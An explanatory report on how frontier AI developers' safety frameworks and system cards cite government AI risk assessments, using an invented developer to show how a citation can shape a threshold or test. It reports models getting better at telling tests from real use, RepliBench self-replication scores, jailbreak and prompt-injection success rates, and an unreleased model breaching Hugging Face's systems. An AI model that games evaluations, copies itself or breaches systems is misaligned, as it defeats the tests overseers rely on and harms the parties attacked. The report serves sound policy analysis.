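# Citation of government AI risk assessments in frontier developers' safety frameworks and model documentation

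## Safety frameworks, system cards and government risk assessments

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish policies and test results on severe harms from those models, such as help with a biological weapon, a large cyberattack or a system that escapes its operators' control. Governments and intergovernmental bodies publish their own assessments of what AI makes possible. A developer can cite these assessments, and the citation may determine what the developer tests for or have no effect.

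### What developers publish, and who reads it

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, tests for and mitigates severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such frameworks, and eleven of the frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons in some form.

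These policies began as voluntary promises, but California now requires them of the largest companies (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to a California Assembly analysis). Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code requires these companies to publish a framework, review it at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

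A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a particular model to report its tests, results and safeguards, whereas the framework sets out what the company will do with any model. Some developers call the document a "model card" or "preparedness report" instead. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* points out that the meaning of "system card" also varies, since one organisation may use it for a whole application and another for a family of models and the decision to release them. The Californian statute requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, in which large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may include this in the system card, so part of a card may be there because the law requires it.

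The risk report is a newer kind of document in which a developer periodically argues how large the remaining risk from its models is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, promises one every three to six months, whether or not a new model has come out. In each report, Anthropic must describe the threat models, the evidence about what its AI models can do and the safeguards in place, and then state how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. Unlike a system card, which can cover only what a model can do, a risk report also needs some view of who might misuse the model and how likely that is, so it is a natural place to cite a government assessment.

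Most readers of these documents are specialists. Anthropic's board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that oversees the company) and at least 200 employees receive the full text of each risk report, while the public gets a redacted version. Outside reviewers may see more than the public does. METR has reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for the model Claude Opus 4.6 and a section of its February 2026 risk report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls the reports valuable for transparency but says they still rely largely on self-reporting.

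Researchers and officials also read the frameworks. METR keeps an index, *Published company policies*, so that people can compare and criticise them, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) bases its evaluation on page-numbered quotations from the policies. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks that large developers find in their internal use of models.

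### From threat model to safeguard

In most frameworks, the developer starts with a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. From this the developer derives a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. The developer then tests whether a model has reached the threshold and, if it has, applies the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls promises of this kind "if-then commitments".

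Fernhill, an invented developer, has a threat model in which a small group with undergraduate training in science wants to make a known biological weapon. The group can find plenty of published information but lacks a specialist's practical judgement. Fernhill worries that its chat model could stand in for a specialist by answering the group's questions and correcting its mistakes.

Fernhill therefore sets its threshold at a model that significantly helps people with basic scientific training to make such a weapon. Real thresholds are similar. Anthropic's refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds" and gives undergraduate degrees in science and engineering as the example.

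Fernhill then tests the model by recruiting volunteers with the right training and giving them harmless tasks that require similar skills. A randomly chosen half can use the internet and the model, while the rest can use only the internet. Experts score the work without knowing who had the model. The difference between the two groups' scores is the uplift, meaning the ability that the model adds to what people could already do with other tools. The size of the uplift depends on which other tools are used for comparison. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, compares against the tools available in 2021. A comparison with last year's chat models would show a smaller uplift for the same volunteers.

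If the group with the model does much better, Fernhill has to add safeguards before release: filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who gets exemptions from the filters, and tighter security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 even without a clear result, because their tests could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. They also warn that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

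Every later step of a risk assessment depends on the threat model. If Fernhill had worried about a state programme with its own experts, a trial with undergraduates would have been the wrong test, however well Fernhill ran it. Governments can probably help most with the threat model, because a developer can measure what its AI model does but is much less able to find out who is trying to build a weapon and where they keep failing.

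### Four kinds of official material

Developers cite several sorts of official document, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

A government risk assessment is a document, written or commissioned by a government or intergovernmental body, on what harm AI could cause, who could cause it and how likely it is. Fernhill could use one to learn whether small groups with little training are a serious concern, and change its threat model to match.

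Process guidance explains how to manage risk but does not estimate how large any risk is, so a company could follow it fully without learning whether biological threats or cyberattacks should concern it more. The usual example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is similar, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as structured guidance on sorting risks and choosing countermeasures.

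A government test result is a finding from a government body's own evaluation of a particular model. Most of the results relevant here come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They concern what one model can do and do not necessarily cover who would use it for harm. They may also be out of date once the developer releases its next model.

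Official lists and classifications sort dangerous agents, for instance by how much harm they could do. They don't assess AI, but a framework can still use them to help define its thresholds. OpenAI's highest biological threshold, as quoted by METR, refers to a new threat "comparable to a novel CDC Class A biological agent" (the CDC is the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention). The reference gives readers some idea of how dangerous the threat would have to be, but it doesn't show that OpenAI consulted any government's view of what AI adds to the danger.

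Some documents are partly official and partly independent, such as the *International AI Safety Report*. World leaders mandated it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, UK AISI supplies part of its secretariat, and the British Crown owns the copyright. Its independent writers had full discretion over the content, and a disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. It counts as a government risk assessment because governments commissioned it, but a developer that cites it is not citing the position of the United Kingdom or any other government.

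### Why a RAND report is not a government document

The American research organisation RAND causes more confusion than any other source, because developers cite it often and so much of its money comes from governments. It is a nonprofit whose sponsors include US agencies, allied governments, foundations, universities and private companies. It runs four federally funded research and development centers, one for the Department of Homeland Security and three for the Department of Defense. RAND describes these centers, which are not government offices, as independent entities that do research for the government and advise its leaders.

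The closest case to a government document is the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which covers AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Congress ordered an assessment of this kind in 2022. The U.S. Code makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency responsible for coordinating it. Their agencies asked RAND's Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center for support, and RAND researchers wrote the assessment (RAND, 2024). The *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center 2022–2023 Annual Report* (RAND, 2024) carries a notice that its contents do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy. The catastrophic risk study is therefore a government-commissioned assessment whose conclusions are RAND's and not necessarily the department's.

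Other RAND reports have no government client. RAND funded *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) with gifts from its supporters. The report sets out five security levels for protecting a model against theft, and Anthropic uses the fourth, "RAND SL4", as a benchmark in its policy. Anthropic's citation shapes a safeguard, but the source is RAND, not a government. Government knowledge may still have reached Anthropic through the report, since 6 of the 32 experts interviewed for it were government national security staff.

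### The six jobs of a citation

A citation of an official document can do six different jobs in a developer's text, and sometimes more than one at once.

| Job | What the citation does |
|---|---|
| Choose a risk domain | Gives the reason for covering a danger, such as biological weapons, at all |
| Set a threshold | Fixes the level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards |
| Design a test | Supplies the people, tasks or comparison that the test uses |
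| Supply evidence | Backs a claim about how large a risk is or what a model can do |
| Show legal compliance | Helps to show that the developer has met a duty |
| Give context | Places the developer's work in a wider discussion |

California requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. A company may cite NIST to meet that requirement without changing its tests, and readers can easily mistake the citation for evidence that it did change them.

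Evidence can also be circular. Bengio and colleagues support their concern about biological weapons partly by noting that AI companies could not rule out dangerous abilities in their own tests. A developer that cited this passage as outside evidence would, to some extent, be citing the industry's own testing.

### Four checks

A citation is shaping if removing it would leave a risk domain, threshold, test or safeguard without its stated basis, and decorative otherwise. Four checks help to tell them apart. The examples below are invented, as are Fernhill and the 90-page health ministry biosecurity assessment they all use.

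Readers can check a citation more easily if it names a specific passage. In the first invented example, Fernhill writes that its approach "draws on" the ministry's assessment, but readers can't tell which of the 90 pages it means or whether the approach reflects the ministry's findings. If Fernhill cited the paragraph on groups with little training, readers could compare the two. Even a footnote with a page number, however, may add nothing to the document.

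A reference to a government assessment is stronger evidence of influence when it appears where the developer makes a decision. Suppose, in a second invented example, that Fernhill mentions the assessment in its foreword, next to a remark about the promise of AI for medicine. That is weak evidence. The same reference in the paragraph that defines the biological threshold is stronger, because Fernhill is deciding there when it must act.

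One way to judge a citation's role is to ask whether deleting it would change anything. An invented threshold might read "help with making an agent in the ministry's top danger tier". Without the reference to the ministry, that threshold has no clear meaning. Another invented passage says "Governments share our concern about biology" and cites the assessment in a footnote. Deleting that footnote would not change which models Fernhill tests or how it tests them. This check covers only the reasons a company states, and its staff may have had others.

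Changes in testing after a government assessment is published can indicate whether the assessment mattered. In the last invented example, Fernhill's January system card reports only a written quiz. In March the ministry publishes its finding that untrained groups fail mostly at hands-on laboratory work. Fernhill's June card cites the finding and adds a practical trial with harmless materials. That would be good evidence that the assessment mattered, and much better evidence than a June card that cited the finding but reported only the same quiz.

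Even so, timing can be misleading. Fernhill might have planned the trial the year before, or copied a competitor. It might also have read the assessment in draft. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were all industry reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report*, so they could have responded to it before it was published. A developer can also change its tests after a classified briefing without citing anything.

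## Government assessments that developers could cite

By December 2026, developers could cite more than a dozen official documents on what AI makes possible, not counting process guidance such as the UK's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Most give a reason to worry about a risk domain, and only a few describe something a developer could measure.

### Two surveys of several risks

The *International AI Safety Report* has the widest scope. A team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first edition in January 2025. It covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm as well as misuse. Two shorter updates followed that year. The first covered new capabilities along with biological and cyber risks. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025), published in November, covered safeguards and risk management.

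The February 2026 edition is narrower. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and used evidence published before December 2025. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its expert advisers. The published list of nominators includes China and the United Kingdom but not the United States.

The two full editions are risk assessments in the strict sense, because they assess how serious the risks are and recommend no particular policy. The November update mostly reviews countermeasures. Its most exact figure concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker writes inputs to get around a model's safeguards. Skilled attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. Developers themselves reported those results, so it would be circular for a developer to cite the figure as evidence.

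The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines assessment with test results. It draws mainly on the institute's own tests of more than 30 frontier systems over two years. The report and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) both appeared on 18 December 2025. The report covers cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society. The institute aimed to show trends rather than compare particular models or developers, and it warns against reading the results as a forecast.

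### Cyberattacks

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI systems can find software vulnerabilities and write malicious code, and that criminals and state-associated attackers already use them. They leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Their most precise figure comes from a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A developer might adopt this score, but it measures an ability that defenders would also want and doesn't indicate who would use it for an attack.

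The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provides more information on attackers. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, builds on its January 2024 paper, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The 2025 report is a risk assessment in the strict sense and covers only cyber intrusion, not influence operations, for example. NCSC combined classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources. It states its judgements in fixed terms, such as "highly likely" or "realistic possibility", each of which stands for a range of probabilities.

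NCSC's central judgement is that AI will "almost certainly" continue to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, leading to more frequent and intense attacks. It expects this to come from better versions of existing techniques rather than new kinds of attack. In the near term, only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced operations. Most other groups would adapt commercial or open-source models, and novice criminals would become more capable, though they would start with little skill.

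Two of its judgements are closer to being testable. The NCSC thought AI would almost certainly further shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation, which had already shrunk to days. It also thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely in the period to 2027, because skilled people would still have to take part.

The judgement about automation quickly became outdated. In its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from less than 9% in late 2023, and that the length of the tasks models could finish alone was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that it had cut the doubling estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5,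 were ahead of both trends.

NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December 2026. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest simulated network the institute had built, which had no planted flaw. It is hard to tell whether this result contradicts NCSC's prediction, because the test was a simulation rather than an attack on a real company and the 2025 assessment does not define "advanced".

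NCSC's newer *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) has projections to 2028, and developers writing a framework now should check it before citing the 2025 document. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, still makes only a general judgement: AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. NCSC has also warned that the UK could face AI-enabled attacks on critical national infrastructure by 2028, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks*.

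### Chemical and biological weapons

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) office for countering weapons of mass destruction finished a report on AI and CBRN threats in April 2024, and the department made it public that June. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the report's central judgement that wide access to advanced AI may create new risks by making malign actors better at conceiving and carrying out CBRN attacks. Mary Ellen Callahan, the assistant secretary in charge of the office, said in GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI would lower the barriers to entry for all actors.

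The DHS report includes both assessment and recommendations. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* describes several recommendations that bear directly on developers. DHS proposed criteria for keeping sensitive data, such as genetic sequences associated with toxicity, out of public databases that AI could train on. It wanted threat training for model testers who passed background checks or obtained security clearances. It also called for federal evaluation standards, with set questions and "thresholds for unacceptably dangerous responses".

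Those standards would have been very useful to a developer, but DHS only recommended that the government create them. FedScoop found it unclear what the recommendation would involve. Callahan told the outlet that the frontier companies wanted to do a good job on these risks but were not quite sure how.

The DHS report also predates late 2024, when the UK AI Security Institute first saw models write feasible laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. On the institute's open-ended questions, specialists with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and by 2025 the best models beat them by up to 60%. The same models still struggled to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

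Bengio and colleagues are more cautious about inferring weapons risk from such scores. They write that AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, but that it remains difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold people back. Someone with a perfect protocol may still be unable to get the materials. A developer could cite this uncertainty as a reason to run practical trials, although the 2026 edition's summary does not specify any.

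### Loss of control

Fewer official sources cover loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Neither the 2025 NCSC assessment nor the DHS report addresses it. Bengio and colleagues judge that current systems lack the capabilities to pose this risk but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

The UK AI Security Institute has measured some of those capabilities with RepliBench, a set of tasks a model would need to perform to copy itself across the internet. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

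A developer could adopt these tasks, but it would still have to decide what score would indicate danger. The institute warns that the tasks are simplified and that success on them does not guarantee success in the real world. It had also found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

### Chinese models

CAISI publishes evaluations of Chinese models because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to. The evaluations report government test results, but the first also came with a political message. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, the commerce secretary calls reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

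CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. CAISI later found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, trailed American models, even older ones, on cyber and software tasks.

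On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a statistical method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*). The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimated the abilities from the results and looked for when American models had reached DeepSeek V4 Pro's level.

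DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of only two months. CAISI's estimate is probably more reliable, because CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public. But a gap in months measures how capable a model is relative to its competitors, not how much harm someone could do with it.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) covers misuse in more detail. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct, so the biology result can't show how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

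The newest document on Chinese models is a congressional report of 20 November 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners in the investigation made five findings, grouped their recommendations under five headings and added a classified annex. Most of the findings concern adoption, cost and American dependence on the models. The fifth is that risks are growing as Chinese models improve, and that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how the models behave.

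These documents are mainly useful to American developers as evidence of what attackers can already get elsewhere. Anyone can download and run GLM-5.2, so it belongs among the "other tools" against which a developer measures uplift.

### Turning one judgement into a test

In its 2025 assessment, NCSC wrote that AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities by 2027, and that systems without the latest security fixes would therefore face more attacks. A known vulnerability is a flaw for which the vendor has already issued a fix. Suppose Fernhill, a hypothetical developer, wants to test whether its new model would help attackers exploit these flaws.

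Fernhill first has to choose which threat actors to study, because NCSC uses the term for everyone from state agencies to novices. NCSC expects AI to make novice criminals more capable, though from a low base, so Fernhill recruits forty IT workers with a year's experience and no background in hacking. Professional hackers would have required a test that measured how much time the model saved them, because most would probably succeed without it.

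Fernhill sets up ten isolated servers as targets, each with a different published flaw. The flaws have to be newer than the model's training data, since otherwise the model might repeat an exploit it had seen. Fernhill leaves the servers undefended, which makes the test cheaper but less realistic.

The baseline is harder to choose because NCSC expects AI to "enhance" what attackers can do but does not specify the tools they would otherwise have. It also believes attackers are almost certainly using AI already, so a comparison with people who have no AI would exaggerate what Fernhill's model adds. Fernhill gives every volunteer the internet, standard hacking tools and GLM-5.2. Half of them, chosen at random, also get the new model.

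Fernhill then has to decide how large an improvement would cross its capability threshold. NCSC's judgement doesn't specify a size. "Almost certainly" expresses how likely an improvement is, so even a tiny one would make the judgement true. Fernhill decides that its model crosses the threshold if the volunteers who have it break into at least twice as many servers in three days as the volunteers who don't.

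| Element | What NCSC supplies | What Fernhill adds |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Threat actors" of every kind | IT workers with one year's experience |
| Target | Systems without the latest security fixes | Ten undefended servers with recent flaws |
| Baseline | No stated comparison | The internet, hacking tools and GLM-5.2 |
| Pass mark | A probability, with no size of effect | Twice as many servers in three days |

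If the comparison group breaks into an average of two servers and the group with the new model breaks into five, the model crosses Fernhill's threshold and needs stronger safeguards. If Fernhill had set the threshold at seven servers out of ten, it could have released the model without stronger safeguards after the same result. NCSC's assessment gives no reason to prefer either rule.

Fernhill has no way to test part of the judgement. Whether unpatched systems face more attacks depends on how many criminals take up the tools and how quickly owners install fixes, and a test with forty volunteers can't measure either.

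If Fernhill cited the NCSC assessment in its framework, the assessment could have shaped the choice of cyberattacks as a risk domain, and perhaps the choice of novices. Fernhill could delete the citation from its description of the test without changing the servers, the comparison or the pass mark.

### Why the risk is easier to cite than the test

NCSC estimates what will happen to the UK when many attackers, tools and defenders interact, whereas Fernhill wants to know what one model adds for one kind of user. A sound NCSC assessment can justify Fernhill's concern about cyberattacks, but Fernhill would still have to decide nearly all of the test design.

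The intended readers matter too. NCSC wrote for businesses, the self-employed, the public sector and cyber security professionals. An IT manager deciding how quickly to install security fixes can act on "almost certainly". Bengio and colleagues wrote for policymakers, and many of DHS's recommendations are for federal agencies. None of the three had to set the score at which a company should hold back a model.

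Officials also have good reason to leave out details. To prevent misuse, the UK AI Security Institute does not disclose its high-risk tasks. A public list of the steps at which novices fail to make a weapon would help Fernhill design a better trial, but it would also show novices what to work on.

Precise statements also go out of date sooner. The institute replaced its estimate of an eight-month doubling time within about three months. NCSC's judgement that AI makes intrusion more efficient has lasted better because it is general. A developer that revises its framework once a year may well prefer to cite the general statement.

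### Assessments specific enough to test

The strongest exception is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, released on 23 July 2026. Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two institutes had it attack The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They also noted that the simulation was easier than a real attack because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route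 through the network.

They ran a second test that other developers could repeat more easily because it uses a public benchmark, ExploitBench. The benchmark consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

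In biology, the best candidate is a study in the trends report. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for viral recovery (producing live virus in a laboratory). Some could use frontier models and others only the internet. The institute marks protocols for feasibility on a 10-point scale, where a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. It also checked selected AI-written protocols in a laboratory to validate the scale.

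The AI group's odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times those of the internet group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the figure for the AI group would be about 54%. A developer could copy this design with few changes, but it would have to write its own tasks.

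The table applies the four elements of Fernhill's test to one judgement or result from each of six documents.

| Document | Kind | Actor | Target | Baseline | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026, on biological weapons | Risk assessment | Novices | Weapon development | Not stated | Not stated |
| NCSC, 2025, on known vulnerabilities | Risk assessment | Any attacker | Unpatched systems | Not stated | Not stated |
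| DHS, 2024 | Assessment and recommendations | Malign actors | CBRN attacks | Not stated | Recommended but undefined |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025, on protocols | Assessment and test results | Non-experts | Viral recovery protocol | Internet alone | Five out of ten for a feasible protocol |
| CAISI, 2026, on GLM-5.2's refusals | Test result | Not stated | Ten exploit tasks | Other models | Not stated |
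| UK AISI and CAISI, 2026, on Kimi K3 | Test result | Attacker with initial access | Network of about 20 machines | Expert time and other models | All 32 steps |

Even the two most complete rows define only what counts as success at a task, not a capability threshold. Kimi K3 finished the simulated attack once in ten attempts, and the best American models did so six or seven times. A developer that adopted the test would still have to decide for itself whether one success is too many.

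## OpenAI's frameworks and system cards

OpenAI names no government risk assessment in either of its two published safety frameworks or in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. It does refer to official standards, new laws and, in one threshold, a US government ranking of biological agents.

### Two frameworks

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. The framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, in which models speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

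OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed on 28 May 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the framework addresses legal duties in California and the European Union, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new framework has three tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, the upper two repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. The new framework also has tiers for loss of control and a short, exploratory passage on harmful manipulation.

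On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of OpenAI's unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI thought that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and still linked to version 2 of the framework, from April 2025. The GPT-6 system card came out two days later, so its ratings use that version.

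### What OpenAI names

In the introduction to its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that its approach is "informed by" ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and by the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. It also credits frontier safety laws, METR's original proposal for such frameworks and industry best practice. OpenAI does not mention ISO 42001 or the NIST framework again in the document, and removing both citations would not change any of its tiers, tests or safeguards. The citations may, however, help the company show that it has met a legal duty.

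A government risk assessment would fit best in the passage on how OpenAI identifies risks. There the company says it uses its own research and, "where appropriate", feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies, the US government, the European Commission and other agencies. The 2025 Preparedness Framework has nearly the same sentence, but it refers to "the U.S. government and its partners" and doesn't mention the Commission. OpenAI probably added the Commission because of the new document's role under EU law, since it doesn't mention any Commission findings.

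"Feedback" could mean a published report, a classified briefing or a phone call, and OpenAI decides when it is appropriate. A reader can't tell from this sentence whether, for instance, the Department of Homeland Security's 2024 report on AI and CBRN threats played any part.

Official feedback can still influence the tests, because OpenAI's threat models draw partly on this broad risk assessment. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, approves the threat models.

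OpenAI is more open about what it has taken from competitors. It tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm;
- OpenAI can measure the capability;
- the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars;
- nobody could cause the same harm with existing tools, such as those of 2021;
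- the harm would be immediate, or nobody could prevent it once it had begun.

In one footnote, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with partly inspiring these criteria, and in another it compares two of its internal reports to Anthropic's. Meta's framework comes closer to shaping the choice of risk domains than any official document that OpenAI names. Government assessments deal with who might cause a harm and how bad it would be, so they could have supported the first and third criteria in particular. OpenAI explains why each of its three areas could lead to severe harm but cites no outside evidence.

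The Preparedness Framework mentions US government standards only for security. OpenAI writes that its practices "align with" NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. It then lists the practices it requires for High models, such as multi-factor authentication and independent audits, without linking any of them to a particular control in the catalogue.

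| Official material | Where OpenAI names it | Risk domain | Job | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Frontier Governance Framework, introduction | All | Context, perhaps legal compliance | Decorative |
| Californian and EU AI law | Frontier Governance Framework, introduction | All | Legal compliance | Shaping: defines which models the document covers |
| NIST SP 800-53 and FedRAMP | Preparedness Framework, security appendix | Theft or misuse of models | Context | Decorative |
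| CDC "Class A" | Both frameworks, highest biological threshold | Biological weapons | Set a threshold | Shaping at the margin |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites even less official material. As of 29 September 2026, the card, including its appendices on two cheaper models and a line of always-on agents, mentioned neither ISO 42001 nor NIST. It has 13 references: four on health, four on general benchmarks, three on monitoring a model's written reasoning, one on automated attacks and one on a biology benchmark. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote one of the papers on reasoning, but OpenAI doesn't cite the *International AI Safety Report* that he leads. The card names UK AISI as a tester of the model, but not as a source on the risks.

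### The CDC category as a threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's highest biological threshold if it can help an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as one "comparable to a novel CDC Class A biological agent". It also reaches the threshold if, with tools and equipment attached, it can complete the whole process of making a "regulated or novel biological threat" without human help. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards.

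Category A is a CDC term. Around 2000, the agency sorted germs and toxins that terrorists might use into three categories, so that health services would know what to prepare for first. Category A has the highest priority. Its agents are easy to spread or pass from person to person, can kill many people, might cause panic and require special preparation. They include those that cause anthrax, smallpox, plague, botulism, tularemia and Ebola. Category B agents are somewhat harder to spread and less deadly, and Category C covers emerging pathogens that someone could engineer for mass use.

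OpenAI cites the CDC's Category A only as an example in its threshold. In the Preparedness Framework, it also describes the category as "high mortality, ease of transmission" and warns that such an agent could cause millions of deaths, so a biologist who had never heard of Category A could still apply the threshold. The Frontier Governance Framework gives the example without the description. If OpenAI removed the CDC's name there, readers would have only the phrase "highly dangerous", with no indication of how dangerous.

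The gloss also doesn't quite match the category. Anthrax is in Category A because an attacker can spread its spores through the air, even though people rarely catch it from each other. If a model helped an expert design a new bacterium as deadly as anthrax and no more contagious, the bacterium would resemble a Category A agent but might fail OpenAI's test of "ease of transmission". The reference to the CDC could then determine whether OpenAI had to halt development.

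A novel agent wouldn't be on the CDC's list, so someone would have to judge where it would rank. OpenAI doesn't specify who, but presumably the Safety Advisory Group would decide.

The word "regulated" may depend more on official material than the CDC example does, because governments decide which pathogens are regulated. OpenAI does not specify a country or list. Without the word "regulated", the second part of the threshold would cover only novel threats, so it would exclude a model that could make smallpox without human help.

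In the system card, OpenAI restates the Critical threshold but leaves out the CDC and the word "regulated". The four tests it uses for this threshold don't involve the CDC category either, and could have stayed the same if OpenAI had written "Category B" in its framework. In one, the model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will package. The others concern mutations of a human protein, how easily bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals, and viruses that infect bacteria. Astra missed the pass mark on all four; on the coronavirus test, it scored 0.45 against a mark of 0.75.

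### A biological test and its source

OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices who want to make a known biological or chemical threat. One of the tests for it, Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting, is based on OpenAI's hypothesis that one of the main things holding these novices back is a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge (what people learn by doing and seldom write down) and the ability to work out why an experiment failed.

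To test for these, OpenAI wrote 60 multiple-choice questions with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The questions cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release. Some should be answerable only by people who have tried the procedure. OpenAI set the pass mark at 80%, which is what experts scored when OpenAI counted only their most common answer to each question.

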